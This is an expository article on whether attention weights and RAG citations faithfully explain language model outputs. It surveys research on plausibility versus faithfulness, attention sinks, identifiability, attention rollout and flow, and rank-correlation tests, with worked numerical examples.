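# Attention weights and retrieved sources as explanations of what language models say

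## How attention and retrieval work, and what counts as an explanation

A language model is a program that takes in text and writes more of it, one small piece at a time. It computes each piece using a very large set of numbers fixed during training, and nobody can read the reason for an answer directly off those numbers. Developers therefore show users something simpler. Some tools highlight the input words that have the largest attention weights, which are numbers the model computes while it combines information from different words. Other systems search a collection of documents before the model answers and print citations beside its claims. Readers naturally take either display as an explanation of why the model wrote its answer. To judge whether it is one, they need to know something about what an attention weight measures and how a retrieved document affects an answer.

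### What an attention weight is

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and gave each token a vector of 512 numbers. The model revises these vectors many times. Attention is the step that carries information from one token's vector to another's. In the sentence "She put the keys on the table and forgot them", for example, the vector for "them" is of little use until it includes information from "keys".

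For that step the model makes three new vectors at each position, multiplying the existing vector by three tables of numbers that it learned in training. The query works like a search term for the position that is to receive information. The key is the label that the model matches against the query, and the value is the content that a position passes on. To update one position, the model compares its query with the keys, turns the results into weights, and adds up the values in those proportions. Vaswani and colleagues write the operation for all positions at once:

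$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here Q, K and V are tables of queries, keys and values, and d_k is the number of entries in a key, which was 64 in their model.

For example, suppose three tokens are available, and the dot products of the query with their keys (found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results) are 16, 8 and 0. Dividing by the square root of 64, which is 8, gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, then divides each result by their total, 11.11. The weights are therefore about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the position receives their weighted sum, about (0.76, 0.33).

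Without the division by 8, softmax would give the first token more than 0.999 of the weight, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such lopsided weights leave training with almost no gradient to follow. Softmax also makes every weight a share of a fixed total. If a fourth token with a score of 2 is added, the first token's weight drops from 0.67 to 0.40, although its key and value stay the same.

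An attention weight is only the proportion of one value vector in one weighted sum. Claiming that it also measures how important a word is to the finished answer requires a separate argument.

### From translation to today's models

Attention began as an addition to recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. Early neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into one fixed-length vector before translating it, and their quality fell on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a separate vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the French translation, their network computed new weights over those vectors. It scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while a comparable network without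 attention scored 17.82.

They also drew the weights as a grid, with English words along one side and French words along the other, and took the bright squares to mark the English words that mattered most for each French word. Some of the patterns made linguistic sense. The form of the French article depends on the word that follows it, so a system translating "the man" into "l'homme" needs to use "man" as well as "the", and the grid showed weight on both.

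This early use of attention for highlighting already had a problem. Two recurrent networks, one running forwards and one backwards, produced each source vector, so the vector at "man" held information about the whole sentence, with an emphasis on nearby words. A large weight at that position was therefore only loosely a weight on the word "man".

Vaswani and colleagues dropped the recurrent network and relied mainly on attention. Their model ran eight attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. It used six layers to read the source sentence and six more to write the translation. For a source of 100 tokens, the six reading layers alone produce 48 grids of 100 by 100 weights, or 480,000 numbers. Anyone who wants to shade the words of a sentence by attention weight must pick one head or average over many, and different heads can weight the words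 quite differently.

A residual connection adds each position's existing vector to the output of the attention step, so earlier content also moves up through the layer without passing through any attention weight. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) note that an attention weight describes one point in the computation, where the vectors may already contain information from other inputs. Vaswani and colleagues had earlier suggested that attention might make models easier to interpret, and they published examples of heads that seemed to follow sentence structure.

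The best-known debate over that hope mostly concerned the older design. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) and *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) disagreed about whether attention weights explain predictions, and both worked mainly with recurrent networks that had a single layer of attention on top. Follow-up work widened the range of models only partly. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) tabulates that work, and among the 22 entries that name an architecture, nine include a transformer and one examines a GPT model, the family that today's chatbots grew out of. A finding about one layer of attention weights over a recurrent network may not hold for dozens of layers with residual connections around them, so it needs to be tested again on those models.

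### Retrieval-augmented generation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives a model text to draw on before it answers. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) built a system from a retriever and a generator. The retriever turned the question into a vector, compared it with stored vectors for 21 million 100-word passages of Wikipedia, and returned the closest few. The generator, a transformer, then received the question joined to a retrieved passage and wrote the answer. Lewis and colleagues called the document index non-parametric memory and the knowledge in the generator's trained weights parametric memory. Many current systems place several passages in the model's input together and add citations, either during writing or afterward. RAG's purpose has changed little. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) still describes it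 as a way to answer factual questions beyond a model's training data, which requires extra storage and computation.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Lewis and colleagues saw this arrangement as an advantage for interpretation because people can inspect the retrieved text. But inspecting it does not reveal whether the answer came from it. An explanation can seem right yet misrepresent the model, and the research literature has standard terms for this difference. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output.

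Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shades random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because shaded punctuation would make them doubt the wrong answers, even though the shading has nothing to do with how the model reached them. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither readers' approval of an explanation nor their success at a task can measure faithfulness. They worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, finds the accompanying explanation convincing, and takes it for the model's actual reasoning.

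Sun's (2026) doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses both terms and adds a third, utility. An explanation has utility if it helps people do what they set out to do. Sun lists attention weights among the techniques for producing highlights, along with methods that delete words or measure how sensitive the output is to them.

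Attention weights blur the distinction more than most explanations do because they are part of the computation, so no second program is needed to estimate them afterwards. But a number can be used in a calculation without playing the role that a reader infers from a shaded word. Jacovi and Goldberg treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be checked, and they give attention as their example.

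Nearly the same distinction applies to citations. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the cited document supports the statement. The citation is faithful only if the system also retrieved that document and the document had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers Berlin, and cites a document that gives Berlin as the capital. The citation is faithful if the document produced the answer. If the model already had the answer in parametric memory and then found a document that agreed, the citation is correct but unfaithful, a pattern they call post-rationalisation. The output is identical in both cases, so checking the document against the answer can't show which one occurred.

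The correctness of a citation is similar to the plausibility of a highlight, except that a careful person can verify it by comparing the claim with the cited source, whereas plausibility depends on what readers find convincing. A correct citation is therefore useful even when it is unfaithful, because the reader can use it to confirm the claim. But it does not show where the model got the claim. This matters when the model's memory is out of date or biased, or when the reader wants to know whether the system will follow a new document added to the collection.

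Early evidence suggests that an answer need not come from the retrieved documents. On Natural Questions, a set of questions from real users, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly in 11.8% of cases where no retrieved document contained the answer. Clues in the documents may have helped with some of these, but parametric memory had to supply what the documents lacked.

### A case from legal prediction

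*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (Pawar, Palshikar and colleagues, 2025) offers attention as an explanation for legal predictions, where a mistake could have serious consequences. Its model predicts which statutes apply to a case from a description of it, choosing among 100 sections of the Indian Penal Code or ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights.

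A smaller language model first turns each sentence of the case into a vector. For every statute, the system makes queries from the statute's text and keys from the sentences. It computes attention weights with three heads and classifies the case from the weighted averages. As the explanation, it shows the sentence with the largest weight in each head, so a user sees at most three sentences. For a section on theft from a building, one sentence described a complainant who went to check a storeroom and found it open, with his machinery missing.

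That explanation is plausible. Pawar and colleagues expect that a lawyer can use it to reject a predicted statute when the sentences shown beside it make no sense. This check works well if those sentences influenced the model's prediction. If they are merely the ones that most resemble the statute, the lawyer could accept a wrong prediction because the sentences look persuasive.

Pawar and colleagues knew of the 2019 dispute and tested their explanations by removing the displayed sentences and running the model again. The predicted statute disappeared in 43.0% of 59,087 predictions on the Indian cases and in 12.2% of 1,657 predictions on the European ones. When they kept only the displayed sentences, the model still predicted the statute in 70.9% of predictions on the Indian cases and 90.2% on the European ones.

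These figures are hard to interpret. The design favours attention as an explanation, because it has a single layer of weights and each sentence vector comes from one sentence alone, so sentences don't mix before the weights apply. Even so, most predictions did not change when the sentences the system had offered as its reason were removed. Pawar and colleagues suggest that the European case descriptions are long and repetitive, in which case other sentences could have supplied the same information.

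The results do not include how often a prediction changes when the same number of sentences is deleted at random, which would be more informative. The average test case has about 57 sentences in the Indian set and 72 in the European one. The 43.0% figure for the Indian set would strongly support the explanations if random deletion changed 5% of predictions, but only weakly if it changed 35%. The sufficiency figures need the same comparison, particularly for the European set, where the model has only ten articles to choose from and might predict a common one from almost any few sentences.

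### What would count as evidence of faithfulness

Deletion tests are based on the idea that an explanation makes a causal claim. If an explanation identifies a word, sentence or document as the reason for an output, then changing that text should change the output in the way the explanation implies, and by more than a similar change elsewhere would.

Suppose someone edits the document about Germany so that it gives Bonn as the capital. If the model now answers Bonn, the document has influenced the answer. If the model still answers Berlin, it may have used the document while it agreed with the model's training, and fallen back on that training once the two disagreed. Wallat and colleagues allow for this in their requirement that, after such an edit, a model whose citation was faithful should either produce a different statement or reach the same one by another route, such as a different document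 or its own memory. They also require that adding irrelevant documents to the input not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. Both conditions are necessary, so a citation that fails either is suspect, but passing both does not prove that it is faithful.

Bastings and Filippova note that deleting a word may leave a sentence unlike anything in the model's training data. The output may then change because the input is odd, regardless of what the missing word contributed. Replacing a fact with another of the same kind, as in the Bonn example, keeps the text looking normal and makes the expected answer specific, but the experimenter has to know what that answer should be.

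Some published tests don't have this causal form. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some researchers assume two models that make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so they reject any method that explains the two differently. Others assume that a model reasons similarly on similar inputs whenever its outputs are similar, so they reject any method whose explanations vary between such inputs. Both assumptions may be wrong, because two calculations can reach the same result in different ways, and two different explanations may then both be right.

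Explaining an output by shading words in the input also assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Ordinary language regularly violates this assumption. In "not good", the meaning comes from the two words together, so shading each word separately can't represent it.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected every explanation method to fail on some inputs. An explanation is simpler than the model and so leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input where it doesn't match what the model does. They proposed asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and range of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

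## What the mathematics says an attention weight leaves out

The attention formula shows that a weight is only one factor in a head's output, so the value vectors and the rest of the model can change how much a token matters while its weight stays the same. Several of the resulting gaps between a token's weight and its influence can be proved to exist in any model with this design. Their size in a particular model depends on its learned parameters and has to be measured.

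### The size of what a weight multiplies

Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.8 on a comma and 0.2 on the word "refund". The comma's value vector has length 0.1 and the one for "refund" has length 2.0 (length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries). The comma adds a vector of length 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 to the sum, and "refund" adds one of length 0.2 × 2.0 = 0.40. A heatmap would give the comma four times the shading, although the vector "refund" adds is five times as long.

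Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, turned this observation into a method. They wrote a head's output at position i as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)\,W^O$$

Here x_j is the vector at position j and α is the attention weight. W^V and b^V produce the value vector, and W^O converts the head's result back to the width of the model's other vectors. Their norm-based analysis reports the length of αf(x), the vector that each position adds, instead of α.

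The formula allows weights and contributions to differ, but they differ in practice only if the lengths of f(x) vary. Kobayashi and colleagues measured these lengths on 992 Wikipedia passages in BERT, a Google transformer that reads a whole text at once and has 144 heads. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, a moderate spread. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.06.

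BERT's input includes a special marker, the separator, after each passage, and earlier analysts had noticed that many heads give it very large weights. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the separator's weight and the length of its vector. Its short vectors largely cancelled its large weights, so it was among the tokens that contributed least. More common words also tended to have shorter vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75 between length and frequency rank), but frequency had almost no relation to weight.

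Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a German-to-English translation model. They guessed which German word each English word came from by choosing the one with the largest attention weight or the largest contribution, then compared the guesses with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 using weights and 25.0 using contributions. Both did badly when averaged over all layers, at 68.5 and 60.4. Agreement with human annotations is closer to evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, since the model may translate a word using information that no annotator would mark.

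A vector's length does not measure its direction, so two positions that add (2, 0) and (−2, 0) both score highly even though they cancel out. Later layers may also make no use of a long vector or depend heavily on a short one.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink, a token that receives large weights but contributes little content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) introduced the term, though other researchers had described the pattern in 2019 as "null attention" or a "no-op", a programmer's word for an instruction that does nothing. In models that write text from left to right, where each position can use only itself and earlier positions, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a marker for the start of the text.

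Sinks are very common. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) counted the heads whose average weight on the first token was above 0.3. In Llama 3 8B, an openly available model from Meta, 99.0% of heads passed that threshold on ordinary text and 91.2% on random tokens, so sinks have little to do with the meaning of the text. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter threshold of 0.8, which was passed by 46.0% of heads in Llama 3.1 8B and 78.3% of the 16,128 heads in the 405B version. A 2026 survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers*, also lists sinks in image and multimodal models.

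The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to add at a given position still has to put its weight somewhere. If it puts the weight on a token with a very short value vector, it adds almost nothing. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors in Llama 3 8B were far shorter than the average for other tokens.

Gu and colleagues then tested the explanation by training small models. In one, they gave every head an extra slot with a learnable key and a value fixed at zero, so weight on the slot added nothing to the head's output. The slot became the sink in about 73% of heads, no head had a sink on the first token, and the model predicted text as well as before. When they gave the slot a long fixed value vector instead, the sinks largely returned to the first token. They also tried replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which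 scores each token between 0 and 1 without requiring the scores to add up to a fixed total. In a model with a billion parameters, this reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1% to 2.5% and made predictions slightly worse.

Barbero and colleagues asked how idle heads help a model. Every attention layer blends vectors, and after enough blending they become hard to tell apart. A head that puts its weight on a sink leaves the other vectors nearly unchanged. In Gemma 7B, a Google model, they changed one word of the input, such as "greatest" to "best", and followed the effect through the layers. The effect spread much further when they removed the start marker. They also examined a head in Gemma's first layer that acts when the previous token is an apostrophe. Otherwise, the head puts its weight on the start marker, which had the shortest value vector of the tokens they plotted.

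Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a sink is unavoidable for one artificial task. The model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token and zero at every other position. To compute the average, it has to keep the content of those tokens in their value vectors. At the other positions, any weight on those tokens would make the output nonzero. Since softmax weights must add up to one, the weight has to go to the start marker, which has no content. In a single-layer softmax model with small enough error, the weight on the marker is arbitrarily close to 1 at every non-trigger position, for all but a small fraction of inputs. With several layers, the theorem guarantees this only for at least one layer and one position. Ran-Milo also constructed a model that solves the task with no weight on the marker, using attention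 scores that need not add up to one. The theorem covers only this task, and the evidence that real heads do something similar comes from observations like the apostrophe head.

It is less clear what starts a sink inside a trained model. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that in Llama 2 7B the sink appears around layer 2, the same layer where the first token's vector suddenly becomes very long, and proposes that this jump in length triggers the sink. But an earlier experiment suggests that a sink doesn't need such a jump. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a variant in which the largest internal values dropped from about 1,050 to 125, and the first token still received 29.7% of the weight.

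Their main proposal was a gate, which multiplies each entry of a head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Y is the head's output, X holds the vectors about to receive it, W_θ is a learned matrix, and σ is the sigmoid function. With the gate, the model's predictions improved, and the average attention weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8% overall and from 83% to 4% in one layer.

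A heatmap from a gated model would look much cleaner, but it would also leave out the gate's effect. The gate values averaged only 0.116, so the gate removed most of what the heads produced. A head can spread its weight over meaningful words while the gate blocks nearly all of the result. In a model without the gate, a reader can at least tell from a large weight on the sink that the head is doing little.

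People who draw heatmaps of ungated models often drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights to fill the colour range, which hides how much weight the first token received. Suppose one head gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three words, and another gives 0.99 to the first token and 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002 to the same words. After rescaling, the two heatmaps are identical, even though the second head gives the words a hundredth of the weight.

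A sink can still be important to the model. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the start marker always in place and then removed it. The model's average error on new text rose from 2.69 to 7.56, meaning that the typical probability it gave to the correct next token fell from about 7% to 0.05%. Without the marker, its weight has to go to other tokens, and their content is added in large amounts to positions that had been receiving almost nothing. A deletion test would rank the marker among the most important tokens in the input, while norm-based analysis would rank it near the bottom. Both would be correct, because the marker supplies little content but the model depends on it.

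### Different weights with the same output

Later layers receive only the weighted sum, so two sets of weights that give the same sum have the same effect on the rest of the model. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, proved that more than one set of weights gives the same sum whenever the text is long enough.

Take 512 tokens with value vectors of 64 numbers each, the size that BERT uses. Write the weights at one position as a row a of 512 numbers, and stack the value vectors in a table V with 512 rows and 64 columns. The head computes aV, which has 64 entries. Now look for a change δ to the weights that leaves the output alone:

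$$(a+\delta)V=aV \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \delta V=0$$

The condition δV = 0 consists of 64 equations in 512 unknowns. Its solutions form the null space, whose dimension is 512 minus the rank of V (the number of independent columns). The rank is at most 64, so the weights can change in at least 448 independent directions with no effect.

A change δ must keep the attention weights non-negative and adding up to one. Keeping the total at one adds a single equation, that the entries of δ sum to zero, which leaves at least 447 directions. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so every weight can fall a little without becoming negative. A small enough step in any of these directions is therefore allowed. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) objects that the δ in the basic argument might break these rules, but Brunner and colleagues had already answered this objection in their own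 paper. The 2024 paper also proves that alternatives obeying the rules exist once the number of tokens exceeds the length of a value vector by more than one.

An example with three tokens shows that attention weights can change substantially without changing the output. Suppose the value vectors have one entry each, 1 for token A, 2 for token B and 3 for token C. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2. Adding any multiple of (1, −2, 1) to the weights leaves both their sum and the output the same, because 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and 1 − 4 + 3 = 0. Adding 0.2 times this vector gives weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, which changes token B from the darkest word in a heatmap to the lightest while the output stays at 2.

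The theorem does not guarantee such a large change in a real model, because the weights can move in a given direction only until one of them reaches zero. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, most directions would quickly push some tiny weight below zero, so there may be very little room to change the weights. Brunner and colleagues point out that there might be no alternative if one token had all the weight. Many heads with strong sinks are close to that extreme.

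*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) sets a stricter condition, that the head must be able to produce the alternative weights by comparing queries and keys. If the keys stay fixed and a query has 64 entries, the head can reach only a 64-dimensional family of weightings, and matching the 64 entries of the output imposes about 64 constraints. By that rough count, a head usually has no nearby alternative that it could have computed. The null-space proof shows that the output doesn't determine the weights, but not that the model could have arrived at other ones. The alternative weights in that proof leave the head's output unchanged, whereas the adversarial weightings that researchers have found by search only have to leave the model's final prediction roughly the same.

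Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect and displaying the rest, which they call effective attention. In BERT it equals the ordinary weights for texts shorter than 64 tokens and differs more from them as texts get longer. The large peak on the separator in the middle layers disappears, which agrees with the norm-based result. But effective weights don't always add up to 1. In the three-token case they are about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.43, a total of 0.86, and the largest belongs to token C, whose original weight was only 0.2. Effective weights can also be negative, and it isn't obvious how a reader should interpret a negative share.

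### What a position contains after the first layer

From the second layer on, an attention head reads vectors that already mix information from different tokens. Brunner and colleagues estimated the extent of this mixing in BERT using gradients, which measure how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly. After the first layer, a token accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total influence on the vector at its own position. The median fell to 14.4% after the sixth layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, at 30% of positions, another token had more influence than the original one.

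Brunner and colleagues could still identify the input token from the last-layer vector at its position 93% of the time, using a simple learned conversion. So the label on a heatmap usually names a word that can be recovered from the vector, although most of the influence on that vector comes from other tokens.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the input words. Both allow for the residual connection by assuming that it and the attention step each supply half of the new vector:

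$$A=0.5\,W+0.5\,I$$

W is a layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads, and I is the identity table, in which each position takes everything from itself. Their first method, attention rollout, multiplies these tables together from the bottom layer up:

$$\tilde A_{l}=A_{l}\,\tilde A_{l-1},\qquad \tilde A_{1}=A_{1}$$

A hypothetical two-layer model processes the three-token text "parcel arrived broken" and computes its answer from the position of "parcel". In layer 2, that position gives weights of 0.2 to "parcel", 0.6 to "arrived" and 0.2 to "broken", so a heatmap of this layer would highlight "arrived". In layer 1, however, the positions of "parcel" and "arrived" each give 0.8 to "broken" and 0.1 to each of the other two tokens, while "broken" gives 0.6 to itself and 0.2 to each of the others.

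After the residual adjustment, the layer-2 weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The layer-1 weights on "broken" become 0.4 from "parcel", 0.4 from "arrived" and 0.8 from "broken" itself. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path to "broken" and adds the paths:

$$0.6\times0.4+0.3\times0.4+0.1\times0.8=0.24+0.12+0.08=0.44$$

The same calculation gives 0.355 for "parcel" and 0.205 for "arrived". "Arrived" looked most important in the top layer but comes last here, because its position was mostly passing on information about "broken".

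Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats each one as the capacity of a pipe. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a word's score is the most that could flow to it through the whole network. For "broken", the score is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.8.

| Input token | Layer-2 weight | Attention rollout | Attention flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| parcel | 0.20 | 0.355 | 0.70 |
| arrived | 0.60 | 0.205 | 0.45 |
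| broken | 0.20 | 0.440 | 0.80 |

The flow scores add up to more than one because the method calculates each word's maximum separately. It also takes a lot of computation, since doubling the length of the text multiplies the work by about sixteen, compared with four for rollout.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout and flow on a six-layer transformer that they had trained to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural. For reference, they replaced each input token in turn with a blank and recorded how much the prediction changed. In the last layer, raw attention weights had a rank correlation of 0.29 with this measure, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a sentiment classifier built from a compressed version of BERT, they used gradients as the reference, and the correlations were much lower, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14 respectively. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond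 Attention Visualization* (2020) criticised the evaluation for lacking a standard of importance independent of the model and for comparing the methods only with raw attention.

Attention rollout and attention flow fix one of these omissions but keep most of the others. Neither accounts for the length or direction of value vectors, or for the feed-forward networks between attention steps. Both assume that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, though the proportions in the actual model may differ. Their scores are the same whichever answer a reader wants explained, and they can't be negative, so a word that counted against the answer looks like one that supported it.

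Sinks make this problem worse in models that write from left to right, where Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early tokens. If every layer gives the first token 46.7% of the weight, the average in Qiu and colleagues' model without a gate, then after the residual adjustment each layer passes 23.35% of every other position's share to the first token. None of it comes back, because the first position can attend only to itself. After 32 layers the other tokens together hold 0.7665 to the power of 32, or about 0.02%, so rollout would attribute more than 99.9% of the answer to a marker with almost no content.

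Adding up paths in this way has some mathematical support. Barbero and colleagues proved that the sensitivity of a final vector to an early one can't exceed a sum over paths, much like rollout's, multiplied by a constant for each layer. But in a deep model, these constants can make the limit very loose. Their derivation also treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing an input word would normally change them too.

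### Exact formulas in a one-layer model

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, studied a model small enough to include that effect exactly. It has one attention layer with several heads, and it classifies a text as positive or negative by the sign of a final score. With a single head, the score is

$$f=\sum_t \alpha_t\,W_\ell v_t$$

where v_t is the value vector of token t and W_ℓ is a final row of learned numbers that turns a vector into a score. This makes it easy to see what a heatmap of α omits. Suppose a review contains the words "popular", with a weight of 0.7 and W_ℓv equal to 0.1, and "questionable", with a weight of 0.3 and W_ℓv equal to −2. They contribute 0.07 and −0.6, so the model classifies the review as negative because of the word with less shading. These numbers are invented, but Lopardo and colleagues show a real review in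 which the average attention weights put "popular" first, while gradients and the other methods they tried did not.

They derived the gradient of the score with respect to a token's input vector. For one head it is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}W_\ell^{\top}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,W_\ell\,(v_t-\tilde v)\,W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

Here ṽ is the weighted average of all the value vectors, q is the query, W_k and W_v are the matrices that produce keys and values, and d is the dimension of a key. The term before the plus sign describes how a small change to the token alters the content it passes on. The term after it describes how the change alters the attention weights, and it is zero if the token's value vector equals ṽ. Since α_t multiplies the whole expression, attention and gradients should be somewhat correlated in this model. But everything in the brackets depends on other learned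 numbers, which can reverse the gradient's sign or bring it close to zero.

Lopardo and colleagues then analysed LIME, a popular method that replaces random sets of words with a marker for an unknown word, records the scores, and fits a simple weighted sum to them. For one head and a word that occurs once, LIME's result is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\,W_\ell\left(\alpha_t v_t-\alpha_{h,t}v_{h,t}\right)$$

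where the terms with h belong to the marker at the same position. LIME therefore measures the word's contribution compared with the marker's. If the model happens to treat the marker as mildly negative, a neutral word will look positive, so the choice of replacement affects the explanation.

Lopardo and colleagues conclude from these formulas that gradients and LIME capture more useful information than attention weights, because both include the final step W_ℓ and can be negative. This conclusion is hard to dispute for their model. The gradient formula is exact, while the LIME formula is an approximation for long documents. The proof of the LIME formula assumes that no word is repeated, but the formula still matched LIME's actual output well on reviews that did repeat words.

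The model has only one layer, with no residual connections or feed-forward networks. Lopardo and colleagues expect residual connections to be easy to add. Extra layers are harder, because approximation errors can build up from one layer to the next and the simple relation between the gradient and α_t may not hold. The proof still shows that a token can have a large weight while its effect on the answer is zero or negative, since this can happen even with a single layer. Only experiments can show how often it happens in a model with dozens of layers.

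## Comparing attention weights with other measures of importance

To find out how often attention weight and influence differ in trained models, researchers can rank the tokens of a text by attention weight, then rank them again by a measure based on the model's output, such as gradient importance or leave-one-out. They then calculate how well the two rankings agree. The argument is that the rankings should be similar if attention explains the output.

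### Kendall's tau

The usual measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, which checks every pair of tokens to see whether both rankings put them in the same order. If C pairs are in the same order, D pairs are in opposite orders, and there are no ties, then

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a model classifies "the film was dull" as a negative review, with these invented numbers:

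| Token | Attention weight | Change in output when removed |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| film | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| was | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.06 |

The four tokens form six pairs. The rankings agree on four of them and disagree on two, because attention puts "film" above "was" and "the" while leave-one-out puts it below both. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, even though both rankings put "dull" first.

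### Jain and Wallace's experiment

Jain and Wallace made this comparison on twelve tasks, including classifying film reviews, news articles and hospital discharge notes, answering questions about a text, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The average text length ranged from 8 tokens in the simplest task to 2,188 in one set of hospital notes. Their main model was a recurrent network that processes text in both directions. For contrast, they also trained an averaging encoder, which converts each word to a vector separately, so each vector contains information about only one word before the attention step.

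Their gradient measure was the rate at which the output changes as a word's entry in the input changes, ignoring the sign. They held the attention weights fixed because they wanted to know how much a word matters given the attention the heatmap shows. This leaves out any effect the word has on the weights. Leave-one-out, which includes that effect because the model computes new weights after the deletion, gave similar results.

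| Dataset | Gradient, recurrent encoder | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, recurrent encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (hospital notes) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
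| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

The figures are averages of tau between attention and the other measure, and a range means the average differed between classes. A tau of 0.4 means the two rankings order 70% of pairs the same way. The share is 55% at a tau of 0.1, barely above the 50% expected by chance, and about 85% at 0.69.

Many of the weak correlations were statistically significant, mostly because the texts were long. Attention weights correlated significantly with gradients in at least 99% of IMDB reviews but in fewer than 60% of the much shorter SST sentences, even though tau was slightly higher on SST.

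Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder caused the gap, because each of its vectors can contain information from the whole text, as in the early translation networks. In the averaging model, each gradient computed with the weights held fixed includes the attention weight as a factor, as in Lopardo and colleagues' formula, so the rankings agree to some extent by construction. In the recurrent model, a word affects the output through the vectors at many positions, each with its own weight.

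### Whether a low correlation counts against attention

Gradients and leave-one-out may themselves be poor guides to what the model used. Jain and Wallace agreed that neither is the ground truth and that how high tau should be is subjective. But both measures have a clear meaning in terms of the output, and Jain and Wallace thought people should hesitate to rely on attention when it consistently disagrees with both.

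Unimportant words also affect tau, as the example with "dull" shows, and the problem grows with the length of the text. The average diabetes note has 1,858 tokens, which form about 1.7 million pairs. Only 0.5% of those pairs include any of the five most important words, so tau depends almost entirely on how the two measures rank the other words.

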